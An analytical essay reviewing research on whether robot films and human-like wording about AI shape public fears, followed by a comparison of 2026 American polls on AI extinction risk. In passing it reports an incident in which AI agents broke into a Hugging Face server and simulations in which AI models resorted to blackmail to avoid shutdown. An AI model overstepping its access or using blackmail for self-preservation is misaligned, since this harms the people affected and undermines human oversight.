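The available evidence is anecdotal and proves very little. Articles about the Hugging Face break-in by Mother Jones, The Decoder and The Indian Express don't mention a film in their headlines, although The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI's bots "went rogue", which suggests a mutiny more than a badly chosen measure of success. A real incident gives reporters more to work with than a thought experiment did in 2015, because it has a victim, a sequence of events and an investigator to quote. It gives picture editors nothing new, because there is still nothing to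 see when an agent breaks into a server. The text may therefore have improved faster than the illustrations, and a count would have to record the two separately.

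## Whether films and wording change beliefs about AI

People who complain about Terminator films assume that the films change what the public believes. The scholar Ed Finn stated this assumption in *The New York Times*, calling the killer-robot story a dangerous way to think about AI because stories influence decisions about how such systems should operate. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, responded to him in Good Authority, a site where researchers write about politics. They had tested a similar claim and concluded that films have less influence than Finn thinks, and mostly on people who watch a lot of science fiction.

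### Why a correlation doesn't settle it

Surveys can find that people who watch robot films are more afraid of AI even if no film has ever changed anyone's mind, because people who are already uneasy may be more likely to watch. Suppose 300 people out of 1,000 are already uneasy about technology, and robot films attract 60% of them but only 30% of everybody else. The audience then has 180 uneasy people and 210 others, so 46% of viewers are uneasy, compared with 20% of non-viewers. A researcher who had only those two percentages might conclude that the films had more than doubled the unease. This kind of selection can also hide a real effect. Science fiction attracts plenty of people who love technology, and if the films made them a bit more nervous, they might end up about as uneasy as everyone else.

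Another problem is that researchers usually rely on people to report what they have seen and where their ideas came from, but people can remember an idea after forgetting its source. Someone who first saw a robot uprising in a film at age twelve may sincerely attribute the idea to a news article from last week.

Survey questions can also influence the answers. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Michael Horowitz discussed his finding that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person making each decision. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), also on Duck of Minerva, that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. She wrote that if she had described weapons that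 "turned on their masters", Horowitz would have been the first to complain. They disagreed about whether a survey should supply any context, but both thought that context affects the answers. So a researcher who mentions killer robots and then records fear of them may partly be measuring the effect of the question.

Random assignment solves the selection problem. If a coin flip decides who sees a film, people already uneasy about AI should be about equally common in both groups, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the film. Two of the best-known surveys on AI and popular culture didn't use random assignment.

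### What people watch and what they believe

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas to match the census on age, education and gender. Killer robots came to mind for 527 people and helpful robots for 647, but only 228 people, or 19%, ticked "take over the world" in a list of things AI can do. In the same list, 624 ticked "replace human jobs".

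People who said they got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. If they reported their sources accurately, this is evidence against the theory that films spread the fear of an uprising.

Nader and colleagues found that people who used entertainment as a source were 1.39 times as likely as others to think AI could replace jobs, and 1.39 times as likely to think it could surveil people. The figures for people who used the news were similar, at 1.45 and 1.57. Respondents could tick as many sources and abilities as they liked, so all four links could arise because some people tick more boxes than others, regardless of what they watched.

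The researchers found clearer differences between people who thought entertainment media depicts AI realistically and people who thought it doesn't. The percentages below are based on their published counts. The affection and optimism rows exclude people who answered those questions neutrally.

| Belief | Among people who find the depiction realistic | Among people who find it unrealistic | Reported ratio |
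|---|---|---|---|
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |

The ratios in the last column compare odds, not percentages, which makes some differences look bigger than they are. Nader and colleagues write that people who found the depictions realistic were "nearly 4 times more likely" to imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI, but the percentages, 42% and 15%, differ by a factor of less than three.

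The gap on taking over the world is only five percentage points, though the researchers report it as statistically significant (*p* = 0.005). A standard chi-square test on the printed counts for these two groups gives a *p*-value of about 0.19, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Their test may have included the people who were neutral about realism, of whom only about 15% expected a takeover. Including them would make the result significant, but it would also mean that people who called the depictions unrealistic were more worried than people with no view.

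It is also hard to say which belief came first, because someone who already thinks AI could take over the world has a good reason to find a film about it realistic. People who found the depictions realistic were also more optimistic about AI, which counts against the idea that believing the films means fearing the technology. "Entertainment" here includes *Wall-E* as well as *The Terminator*, and only 35% of respondents called the AI in the Terminator films realistic.

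Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, asked people directly whether stories had influenced them. In December 2022 and January 2023 they surveyed about 510 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. They described four kinds of story about AI in war: AI that gives an army smarter weapons, a malevolent superintelligence that overthrows its creators, machines that raise doubts about what it means to be human, and machines as companions or guardians. Most people knew most of these stories. In all four countries, people most often said that the story about smarter weapons had influenced their thinking. The uprising story came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence and 34% said that none of the stories had influenced them.

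The researchers then asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% of Japanese respondents were unsure. (The article's conclusion wrongly includes France among the countries where most people said yes.) When asked to explain their answer, people most often said "I don't know", including 42% of Americans and 76% of Japanese respondents. Most of those who supported regulation didn't mention popular culture.

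These percentages measure how many people think films influenced them. Respondents may overestimate or underestimate that influence, and they had just read a list of stories about AI in war when they answered. Bode and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. Their open questions are more informative than the percentages because people could raise their own worries. Many wrote about weapons malfunctioning or bad people using AI, rather than machines rebelling. The researchers suggest that the Terminator image might be less influential than many people assume.

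### The "killer robot" label

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them killer robots, and their opponents accuse them of scaring people with science fiction. Carpenter tested the accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, described on Duck of Minerva. Half the sample read a question about the weapons in dry military language, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". In a second question, on whether they supported the campaign for a ban, half read "autonomous weapons" and half read "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Nearly 40% strongly opposed the weapons, and most supported the campaign under either name.

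With 500 people in each group, a difference must be about six percentage points to be distinguished from chance, so the label could still have had a small effect. It might also have had two opposite effects that cancelled out. A reader of the post suggested that comic-book language could make people take the subject less seriously, and Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test that possibility too.

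In a 2018 survey experiment, Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards. Reminding people of the films first had no significant effect in the sample as a whole, though it should have made people more hostile to the weapons if films shape opinion in a simple way. The phrase "killer robots" had no significant effect in the whole sample either.

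People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was even stronger when the film questions came first. In Good Authority, Carpenter and Young call the effect among fans strong but give no figure for it.

The greater opposition among heavy viewers is a correlation, with all the problems described above. The increase in their opposition after a reminder is better evidence, because the researchers decided who got the reminder. It suggests that fans draw on films when they think about weapons. But fans are a small part of the sample, and a small group can easily produce a striking result by chance, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

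When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter and Young conclude that Americans oppose autonomous weapons mostly because of the weapons themselves, not because of films. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out an older influence from films, because the people who got the film questions late had grown up with the same films and just hadn't been reminded of them yet. Opposition to autonomous weapons is also a poor measure of fear of misalignment, since such a weapon can kill people while doing exactly what its owner intends.

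### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

A subtler complaint is that journalists and companies lead readers to imagine a mind when they write that AI systems think, decide and want things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited 900 Americans without a background in computing, who answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles. The researchers analysed answers from the 815 people who got at least seven out of nine questions right on a reading test.

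Four of the packets contained seven or eight pages of neutral explanatory articles. Two were about large language models, and two were about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as Netflix and Amazon. For each subject, the researchers edited the same articles into a human-like version and a plain one. In the human-like version, they wrote about the AI system as doing things itself and used verbs that suggest a mind. For example, they wrote that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version has "the mechanisms behind them".

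The researchers measured the effect of the wording as a difference between two changes:

effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

For example, if worry rose by 0.3 points among readers of the human-like version and 0.2 points among readers of the plain version, the wording would account for 0.1 points. The other 0.2 would come from reading about AI at all, or from answering questions twice. The study measured 13 outcomes, covering who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans will lose control, whether AI will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

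The human-like wording made little or no difference. With both subjects combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the kind of AI that worries people most, the data favoured no effect on seven outcomes, gave weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers, and were inconclusive on the rest, including fear of losing control.

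Hou and colleagues also tested whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind. If it couldn't, finding no effect of wording would mean very little. They gave another group, with 97 people in the final sample, a fifth packet called Doomsday. It contained excerpts from a review of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

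These articles made readers think less well of AI's effect on society and have less confidence in safety testing. The researchers report the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if views changed with how probable they are if views didn't change. The Bayes factor was about 37 for safety testing and about 147,000 for the effect on society. Researchers usually treat anything below 3 as weak evidence. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change, but a factor of 147,000 from fewer than 100 people implies a sizeable change. Views on the responsibility of users and developers and on AI replacing workers stayed about the same. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the subject closest to what the articles were about.

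Hou and colleagues suggest that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its style. This is probably right, but the two halves of the experiment don't support it equally well. The researchers compared readers of the edited packets with each other, but compared Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The questions on safety testing also differed before and after the reading. This doesn't undermine a comparison between groups that answered the same questions, but it could explain part of the apparent change in the Doomsday group. The result on AI's effect on society is more secure because that topic had only one question.

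Changing some verbs in an explanation of Netflix is also a much smaller intervention than replacing the explanation with warnings of catastrophe. The study did not include a second Doomsday text with the human-like wording edited out. Comparing the two versions would show whether "the AI wanted to avoid being shut down" frightens people more than a plainer account of the same event.

Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who read the doomsday text used more human-like language the second time. The researchers call the evidence for this strong. But the printed Bayes factor is 2.67, lower than the 2.89 they call weak elsewhere in the same analysis, so one of the descriptions or one of the numbers must be wrong.

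These findings don't rule out the possibility that The Terminator has contributed to public misunderstanding of AI. Saying that a model "thinks" is very different from depicting a machine that hates people, and the neutral packets contained no robots, revolts or pictures of skulls. The experiment does suggest that discouraging verbs such as "thinks" will do little in the short run to improve public understanding of AI.

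### Watching a whole film

Few experiments show people a film, because doing so takes a whole evening. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students (41 women, average age 21) to watch one of two films from 2012. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine.

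The students who watched the robot film had a clearer idea of what a humanlike robot is. Those with a clearer idea felt more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern still held two weeks later.

This experiment is better evidence that a film can change people's ideas than a survey of viewing habits, but it involved only a small group of students. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the robot film, but not who felt connected to robots, so the link between feeling connected to robots and wanting one could have other causes. *Robot & Frank* could also give someone a clear but completely wrong idea of what service robots can do.

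The film's effect was also favorable to robots, which counts against the idea that robots on screen always frighten people. A hostile robot would not necessarily have an equal and opposite effect. Appel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, in which people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a factual leaflet about it.

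They also cite research on a different mechanism, in which readers pick up false facts from stories and repeat them soon afterwards in a quiz about the real world. When other researchers put the facts into a fantasy setting, people still picked them up, but less often. So people seem to partly discount what they learn from far-fetched fiction. That may help explain why so few people expect killer robots even though so many know about them.

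### Years of exposure

The longest follow-up in any of these experiments was two weeks, while most people have been seeing film robots since childhood. An effect too small to detect after one sitting could still build up over hundreds of films, headlines and jokes. Hou and colleagues raise this possibility about wording, and none of the data discussed here rules it out.

People who haven't been exposed to films about AI are also hard to find. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–2022 and half in 2024–2025. None studied a technical subject, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Even so, when the researchers asked them to describe a very negative future with AI, many thought of *The Terminator* first. About a third sometimes named only a film or series and assumed the interviewer would understand. One student answered,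 "Like the Matrix!" Another described a war between humans and robots, then said it was probably from some film whose title he didn't know.

Stock photos, memes and conversation carry these stories to people who have never seen the films. This makes comparing viewers with non-viewers even less useful. If both groups have had roughly the same exposure to the stories, they may have similar views however strong the influence was. The survey by Nader and colleagues found no link between entertainment and belief in a takeover, which could mean that films have no influence or that they have influenced everybody.

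In interviews with 60 students, Vicsek and Pinter separated what people could imagine from what they expected, which most surveys don't do. The students easily described terrible futures in detail, but their good futures were vague, with better healthcare and more security but little sense of how anyone would live. They didn't usually treat the films as forecasts, though they tended to say that milder versions of the same problems might be real. This suggests that films mainly supply the examples people use when asked how AI could go wrong. Such long-term influence is plausible, but an interview study of this size can't establish how much films contribute.

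Japanese fiction has many friendly robots, so comparing Japan with other countries might help get round the problem. The survey by Bode and colleagues is poorly suited to this, because it asked about weapons and Japan has a pacifist constitution. Japanese respondents took an overwhelmingly negative view of AI weapons, and several explained that they were against war. Growing up with helpful fictional robots evidently doesn't make people approve of armed ones, though it might make them trust other kinds of AI more.

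### What nobody measured

All these studies measured whether people fear AI, approve of it or expect it to do certain things, not whether they understand the misalignment argument. The answer options also often mixed that argument up with the film version. In the survey by Bode and colleagues, the uprising story involves a "malevolent" superintelligence, so no option fits someone who expects disaster without malice. Hou and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI, but not why that might happen. Someone who pictures Skynet and someone who has worked through the off-switch calculation could therefore give the same answer.

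Before their survey, Nader and colleagues held discussions with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin and showed them clips from *Terminator 2*. Only one participant called a doomsday scenario realistic, and that person rejected the film's version of it. They expected a system "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way", which would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This is a fair summary of misalignment, but the only survey option that would have fit their view was "take over the world".

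The closest thing to a test of understanding was a question in the Doomsday packet's reading quiz that asked what "goal drift" means. The correct answer was that an AI's objectives gradually shift away from their original purpose. The researchers used the quiz to remove people who hadn't read the articles, and 97 of the 100 Doomsday readers passed. But they had just read the definition and hadn't been asked about it beforehand, so passing shows only that they were paying attention. To find out whether killer robots hinder understanding, researchers would have to show the picture to half of a sample and then ask everyone why an AI might resist being switched off.

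## How worried the public is, and how the question changes the answer

Pollsters rarely ask people why an AI might resist being switched off, but in the autumn of 2026 they often asked how worried people were about AI. Polls published within about a month of each other found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Most of the gap between these figures comes from differences in the questions.

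### The American polls of September and October 2026

The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It combines the 38% of adults who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

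Public First, a London research firm, ran the second poll online for the news site Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) breaks the 63% down into 17% who thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Common Dreams reported the same result under the title *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Many of these respondents probably do fear it, but Public First asked them about risk rather than fear.

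The lowest figure comes from a poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Far more were worried about hacking (73%) and the loss of many jobs (65%). The Pulse of NH, a New Hampshire radio site, reprinted ABC's report on the poll as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Three more polls from the same weeks asked related questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey for *The Economist* on how serious the risks are. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll on the speed of AI development by the Associated Press and NORC, a research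 organisation at the University of Chicago. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Do you worry that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Most do |
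| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | Very serious: Democrats 53%, Independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
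| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | How high is the risk of extinction from the growth of AI? | High 33% |

### Concern and risk are different things

People who say they are "concerned" about an event may mean that they think it is fairly likely, or that it would be terrible if it happened. A parent can be very concerned about a child being kidnapped while knowing that it almost never happens. Quinnipiac's question also contains "could" and "potentially", so a person can say yes without thinking the event is likely, whereas someone who says there is a "high risk" of extinction is making a claim about the odds.

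A made-up example shows how far this alone can move a result. Suppose ten people privately estimate the chance that AI wipes out humanity as follows: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 50% and 90%. If people call themselves concerned at 2% or above, seven of the ten are concerned. If a moderate risk starts at 5%, six see at least a moderate risk. If a high risk starts at 30%, three see a high risk. The same ten estimates therefore produce results close to all three published figures.

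The cut-offs in the example are guesses, because none of the pollsters attached numbers to their words. Two people can have the same probability in mind and call it "moderate" or "significant". Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist who echoed Jacob Coxon's warning and put the chance above 10%, could reasonably have told Public First that the risk was moderate.

Polls agree much more closely on the share of people giving the strongest answers than on the headline figures. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned. In Politico's, 37% thought the risk significant or almost certain. In ABC's, 33% called it high. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the questions differ, but about a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously. Roughly another third are mildly worried, and whether a headline figure includes them depends on which answers the pollster counts as worry.

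The choice of answers matters too. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 adults were concerned about AI "dominating humans" in the summer of 2025. Respondents could say they were extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned, or that they didn't know the topic, so three answers expressed concern and only one expressed none. Quinnipiac and YouGov also offer a mild no, such as "not very concerned". Verasight's respondents who would have picked that had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all", and the 28% who said "somewhat" probably include quite a few of them.

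ABC's pollsters also asked about extinction alongside hacking, job losses, inequality and people losing the ability to make their own decisions. A person who has just rated hacking a high risk may give a lower rating to something more remote. That would make the extinction figure lower than if the question had been asked on its own, although ABC didn't test this.

Naming AI in the question may also affect the answer. In 2026 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Technology includes both AI and nuclear weapons, so logically this figure should be higher than the figure for AI alone. But when YouGov asked about AI in June 2025, 43% were concerned. The surveys were months apart, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the idea that people find it easier to worry about a named danger.

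### By when?

None of the three main polls gave a date. Quinnipiac asked about future systems, Politico's poll was about what might happen eventually, and ABC's was about the growth of AI. A small yearly risk adds up to a large one if people wait long enough. If the chance is *h* each year, the chance over *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If the annual risk *h* is 1%, the cumulative risk is about 10% over ten years, 39% over fifty and 63% over a hundred. Someone who holds this estimate could therefore truthfully call extinction by AI unlikely in the next decade and likely in the next century.

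Researchers can avoid the problem by stating the period and putting numbers on the labels, as Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did in their 2019 study of American opinion. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* asks how likely each of several global risks is "within the next 10 years", and defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 5%, "unlikely" as 5–20%, and "somewhat likely" as 60–80%. On that scale, the person in the example would answer "unlikely" for the decade and "somewhat likely" for the century. The scale is crude at the bottom, where most of the disagreement about extinction lies. Every "very unlikely" answer is given a value of 2.5%, whether the person believes the chance is one in a million or one in thirty.

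Survey figures seem to be much lower when the question sets a time limit. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed Americans and found that 9% expected AI to cause extinction within ten years. In the same year, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, with no time limit given. Some of the gap comes from asking what people expect instead of what concerns them, and nobody has varied this and the time limit separately.

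### How much people think about it

Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried about AI in daily life, and 72% said little or not at all. A person can honestly answer a pollster's question about extinction and then not think about it again for months.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of all the voters surveyed, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. That is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely.

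Voters who don't call extinction from AI a top issue can still care about it. Voters tend to name problems they expect a politician to do something about this year, such as prices. Some may also feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that he could do nothing to control where AI was going. Most pollsters would count him as concerned, but he would be unlikely to call extinction a top issue.

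Open questions that don't suggest a danger give a similar impression. In the spring of 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked 1,087 adults to say aloud how they felt about AI and sorted the recordings. The largest group, a third of the sample, was concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were weak regulation, lost jobs and misinformation.

Some answers to prompted questions are also hard to reconcile. In a survey that YouGov ran for Yahoo in October 2025, most of the 1,770 respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). If everyone answered both questions, at least one person in ten must have called both likely. Both could be true, since something less intelligent than people can still kill them, but it is unusual to believe both. A simpler explanation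 is that many people judged each statement separately and agreed with whatever sounded plausible.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that a majority of Americans were concerned about the long-term effects of AI on society, though only about half had thought about them with any frequency. That is a reason to expect the results to change with the wording of the question. The public's concern still matters, because people are entitled to an opinion on a subject they have only just considered.

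### Missing answers and different samples

Pollsters also differ in how easy they make it to give no opinion. In ABC's October poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, so nearly everyone took a side. Three weeks earlier, Reuters and Ipsos had asked 1,277 adults online whether AI was having a negative or positive impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% said negative and 11% said positive. The other half were unsure or didn't answer.

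Among people who took a side, 78% were negative in the Reuters poll and 58% in ABC's. The negative shares of all respondents, 39% for Reuters and 57% for ABC, would on their own make ABC's result look much worse for AI companies. Apparently, many people who lean towards "good" when they have to choose will say they aren't sure if the poll offers that answer.

The margin of error can't explain differences of this size. Chance might turn 73% into 70%, but not into 33%. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most about 98 divided by the square root of *n*, in percentage points. This gives 2.2 points for Politico's 2,064 respondents, which matches the published figure. It gives 2.8 for Quinnipiac's 1,202, but the published margin is 3.5, probably because pollsters give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, which makes results less precise.

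The margin of error also covers only chance variation in who gets sampled, not the effects of question wording or differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. Ipsos drew ABC's respondents from a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random and invited to join. Many online pollsters, including YouGov, mostly use volunteers who signed up to take surveys, then weight their responses so the sample resembles the population.

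Weighting by age, sex and education can't correct every difference between a poll's sample and the public. In an earlier YouGov survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. People who join online panels may use AI more than others of the same age and education, and if so, online polls will overstate worry about extinction. This might explain a few points of the gap between Politico's poll and ABC's, but the published results offer no good way to tell.

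### Slow down, pause or stop

Americans want AI development to slow down, and pollsters found this with every wording they tried in the autumn of 2026. It is much less clear how many want it to stop.

| Poll | For slowing or pausing | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | The rest chose another option or none |
| Politico/Public First | 48% pause | 31% continue |
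| Reuters/Ipsos | 55% say slowing down would be good | 13% say it would be bad |

Quinnipiac offered four options, and 77% of people chose one of the two cautious ones. In Politico's poll, people had to choose between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, and 48% chose the pause. That is much lower than 77%, but much higher than the 30% who chose Quinnipiac's option of stopping until somebody can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, even though the two policies are almost the same. This is probably because people who wanted a slowdown could choose one in Quinnipiac's poll, while in Politico's they had to pick a side, and more of them seem to have picked the pause. CBS News headlined its own poll with the same conclusion, that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

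Campaigners for and against a pause could accurately quote 48% and 30% respectively. The figure least open to dispute is probably the 13% in the Reuters poll who said a slowdown would be bad, but Reuters and Ipsos didn't mention any downside to slowing down. When they asked people to choose between safety and staying ahead of other countries, 73% still chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead. Quinnipiac found 86% support for making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

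Many people haven't made up their minds. In Politico's poll, 22% didn't know whether to pause. The figure was only 16% among 2024 Trump voters and 13% among Harris voters, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). It must therefore have been much higher among everyone else, at about a third if the two groups of voters made up 60% of the sample.

The pace question is easier to answer than the policy question because people can say AI is developing too fast without giving anything up. In October, 64% of respondents said so in an AP-NORC poll. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* gives 71% for a YouGov survey from the spring. The seven-point difference doesn't show a decline, because the pollsters, panels and questions were all different.

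Support for a pause isn't new either. In the spring of 2023, 69% of Americans told YouGov they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. But YouGov had first told them that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter calling for one, and that those leaders feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Hearing that experts want something tends to make people more favourable to it, so the difference between this figure and the 48% doesn't show that support has fallen.

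### Has worry risen?

Pollsters can reliably measure a change in opinion only by asking the same question again. A few have done this with AI, and their results differ on when worry rose.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, has the longest series of surveys on public concern about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 37% in 2021, though Pew worded the question a little differently that year. The full series (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows a sudden rise followed by a plateau.

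| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came in the eight months after December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The national figure has hardly moved since then, but worry among adults under 30 has kept growing and reached 55%. Pew's latest survey ended two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so the series can't show any effect of that incident.

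Quinnipiac has repeated a different question, whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that 55% said more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025, which is too large a change to be chance. By late September, people had heard about the break-in and a series of AI company insiders had warned of extinction, but the figure was 53%, about the same as in March. A question about daily life may not pick up the effect of such news, because a person who has become afraid of extinction can still find AI handy for writing emails.

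In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The news story called this the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. Two polls with samples of this size can easily differ by three or four points by chance.

YouGov has asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In a survey of 20,810 adults in April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. In November, YouGov (2023) found that 43% were concerned. A survey with nearly identical wording at the end of 2024, which appears in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, found 36%. In June 2025, the figure was 43%. Concern seems to have dipped and then recovered, with no overall rise in the two years after ChatGPT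 became famous.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about three in ten of the population, their change alone would raise the national figure by about six points. The overall change also depends on moderates.

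In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried about extinction than liberals, but by 2026 liberals were much more worried. Other polls from the autumn show the same divide. In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap was smaller in Politico's, where 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and 17% of each group thought destruction was almost certain. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and people often take their cue from the leader of their party. But that can't fully explain the divide, because conservative concern barely fell while liberals became more worried, perhaps in reaction to Trump, AI companies or the news.

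The polls therefore show Americans' worry about AI growing over several years, rather than appearing suddenly in 2026. General unease jumped in 2023. The expectation of personal harm rose between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, before the summer's incidents, and fear of extinction has risen strongly among liberals.

### Compared with other fears

Extinction came last among the AI risks that ABC's pollsters listed. Besides hacking and jobs, 62% of respondents saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% saw a high risk of greater inequality. Respondents didn't expect much good from AI either. Only 34% saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier, about the same share as saw a high risk of it killing everyone.

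More people now worry about AI's effect on jobs. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

Chapman University in California runs an annual survey of what Americans fear, covering AI alongside dangers unrelated to computers. It surveyed 1,221 adults in April 2026, and the Greek news site Gazzetta reported that AI had entered the top ten for the first time. The top fear was corrupt government officials, with 61.1% afraid or very afraid, followed by a new world war at 58%. AI harming politics was third at 51.9%, and AI harming the economy was seventh at 49.7%.

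The headline is true, but it implies a rise that the survey can't show, because Chapman's researchers first included these questions about AI in 2026. The order is also less meaningful than it looks, since AI harming politics ranked above a loved one becoming seriously ill by only a tenth of a percentage point.

In the Chapman survey, 46% of people who used AI every week were afraid of its effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. YouGov found the opposite pattern for extinction, with frequent users more worried. Familiarity with AI may make some dangers seem smaller and others more believable, but it is just as possible that different kinds of people answered the two surveys. Neither survey can show whether using AI changed anyone's mind.

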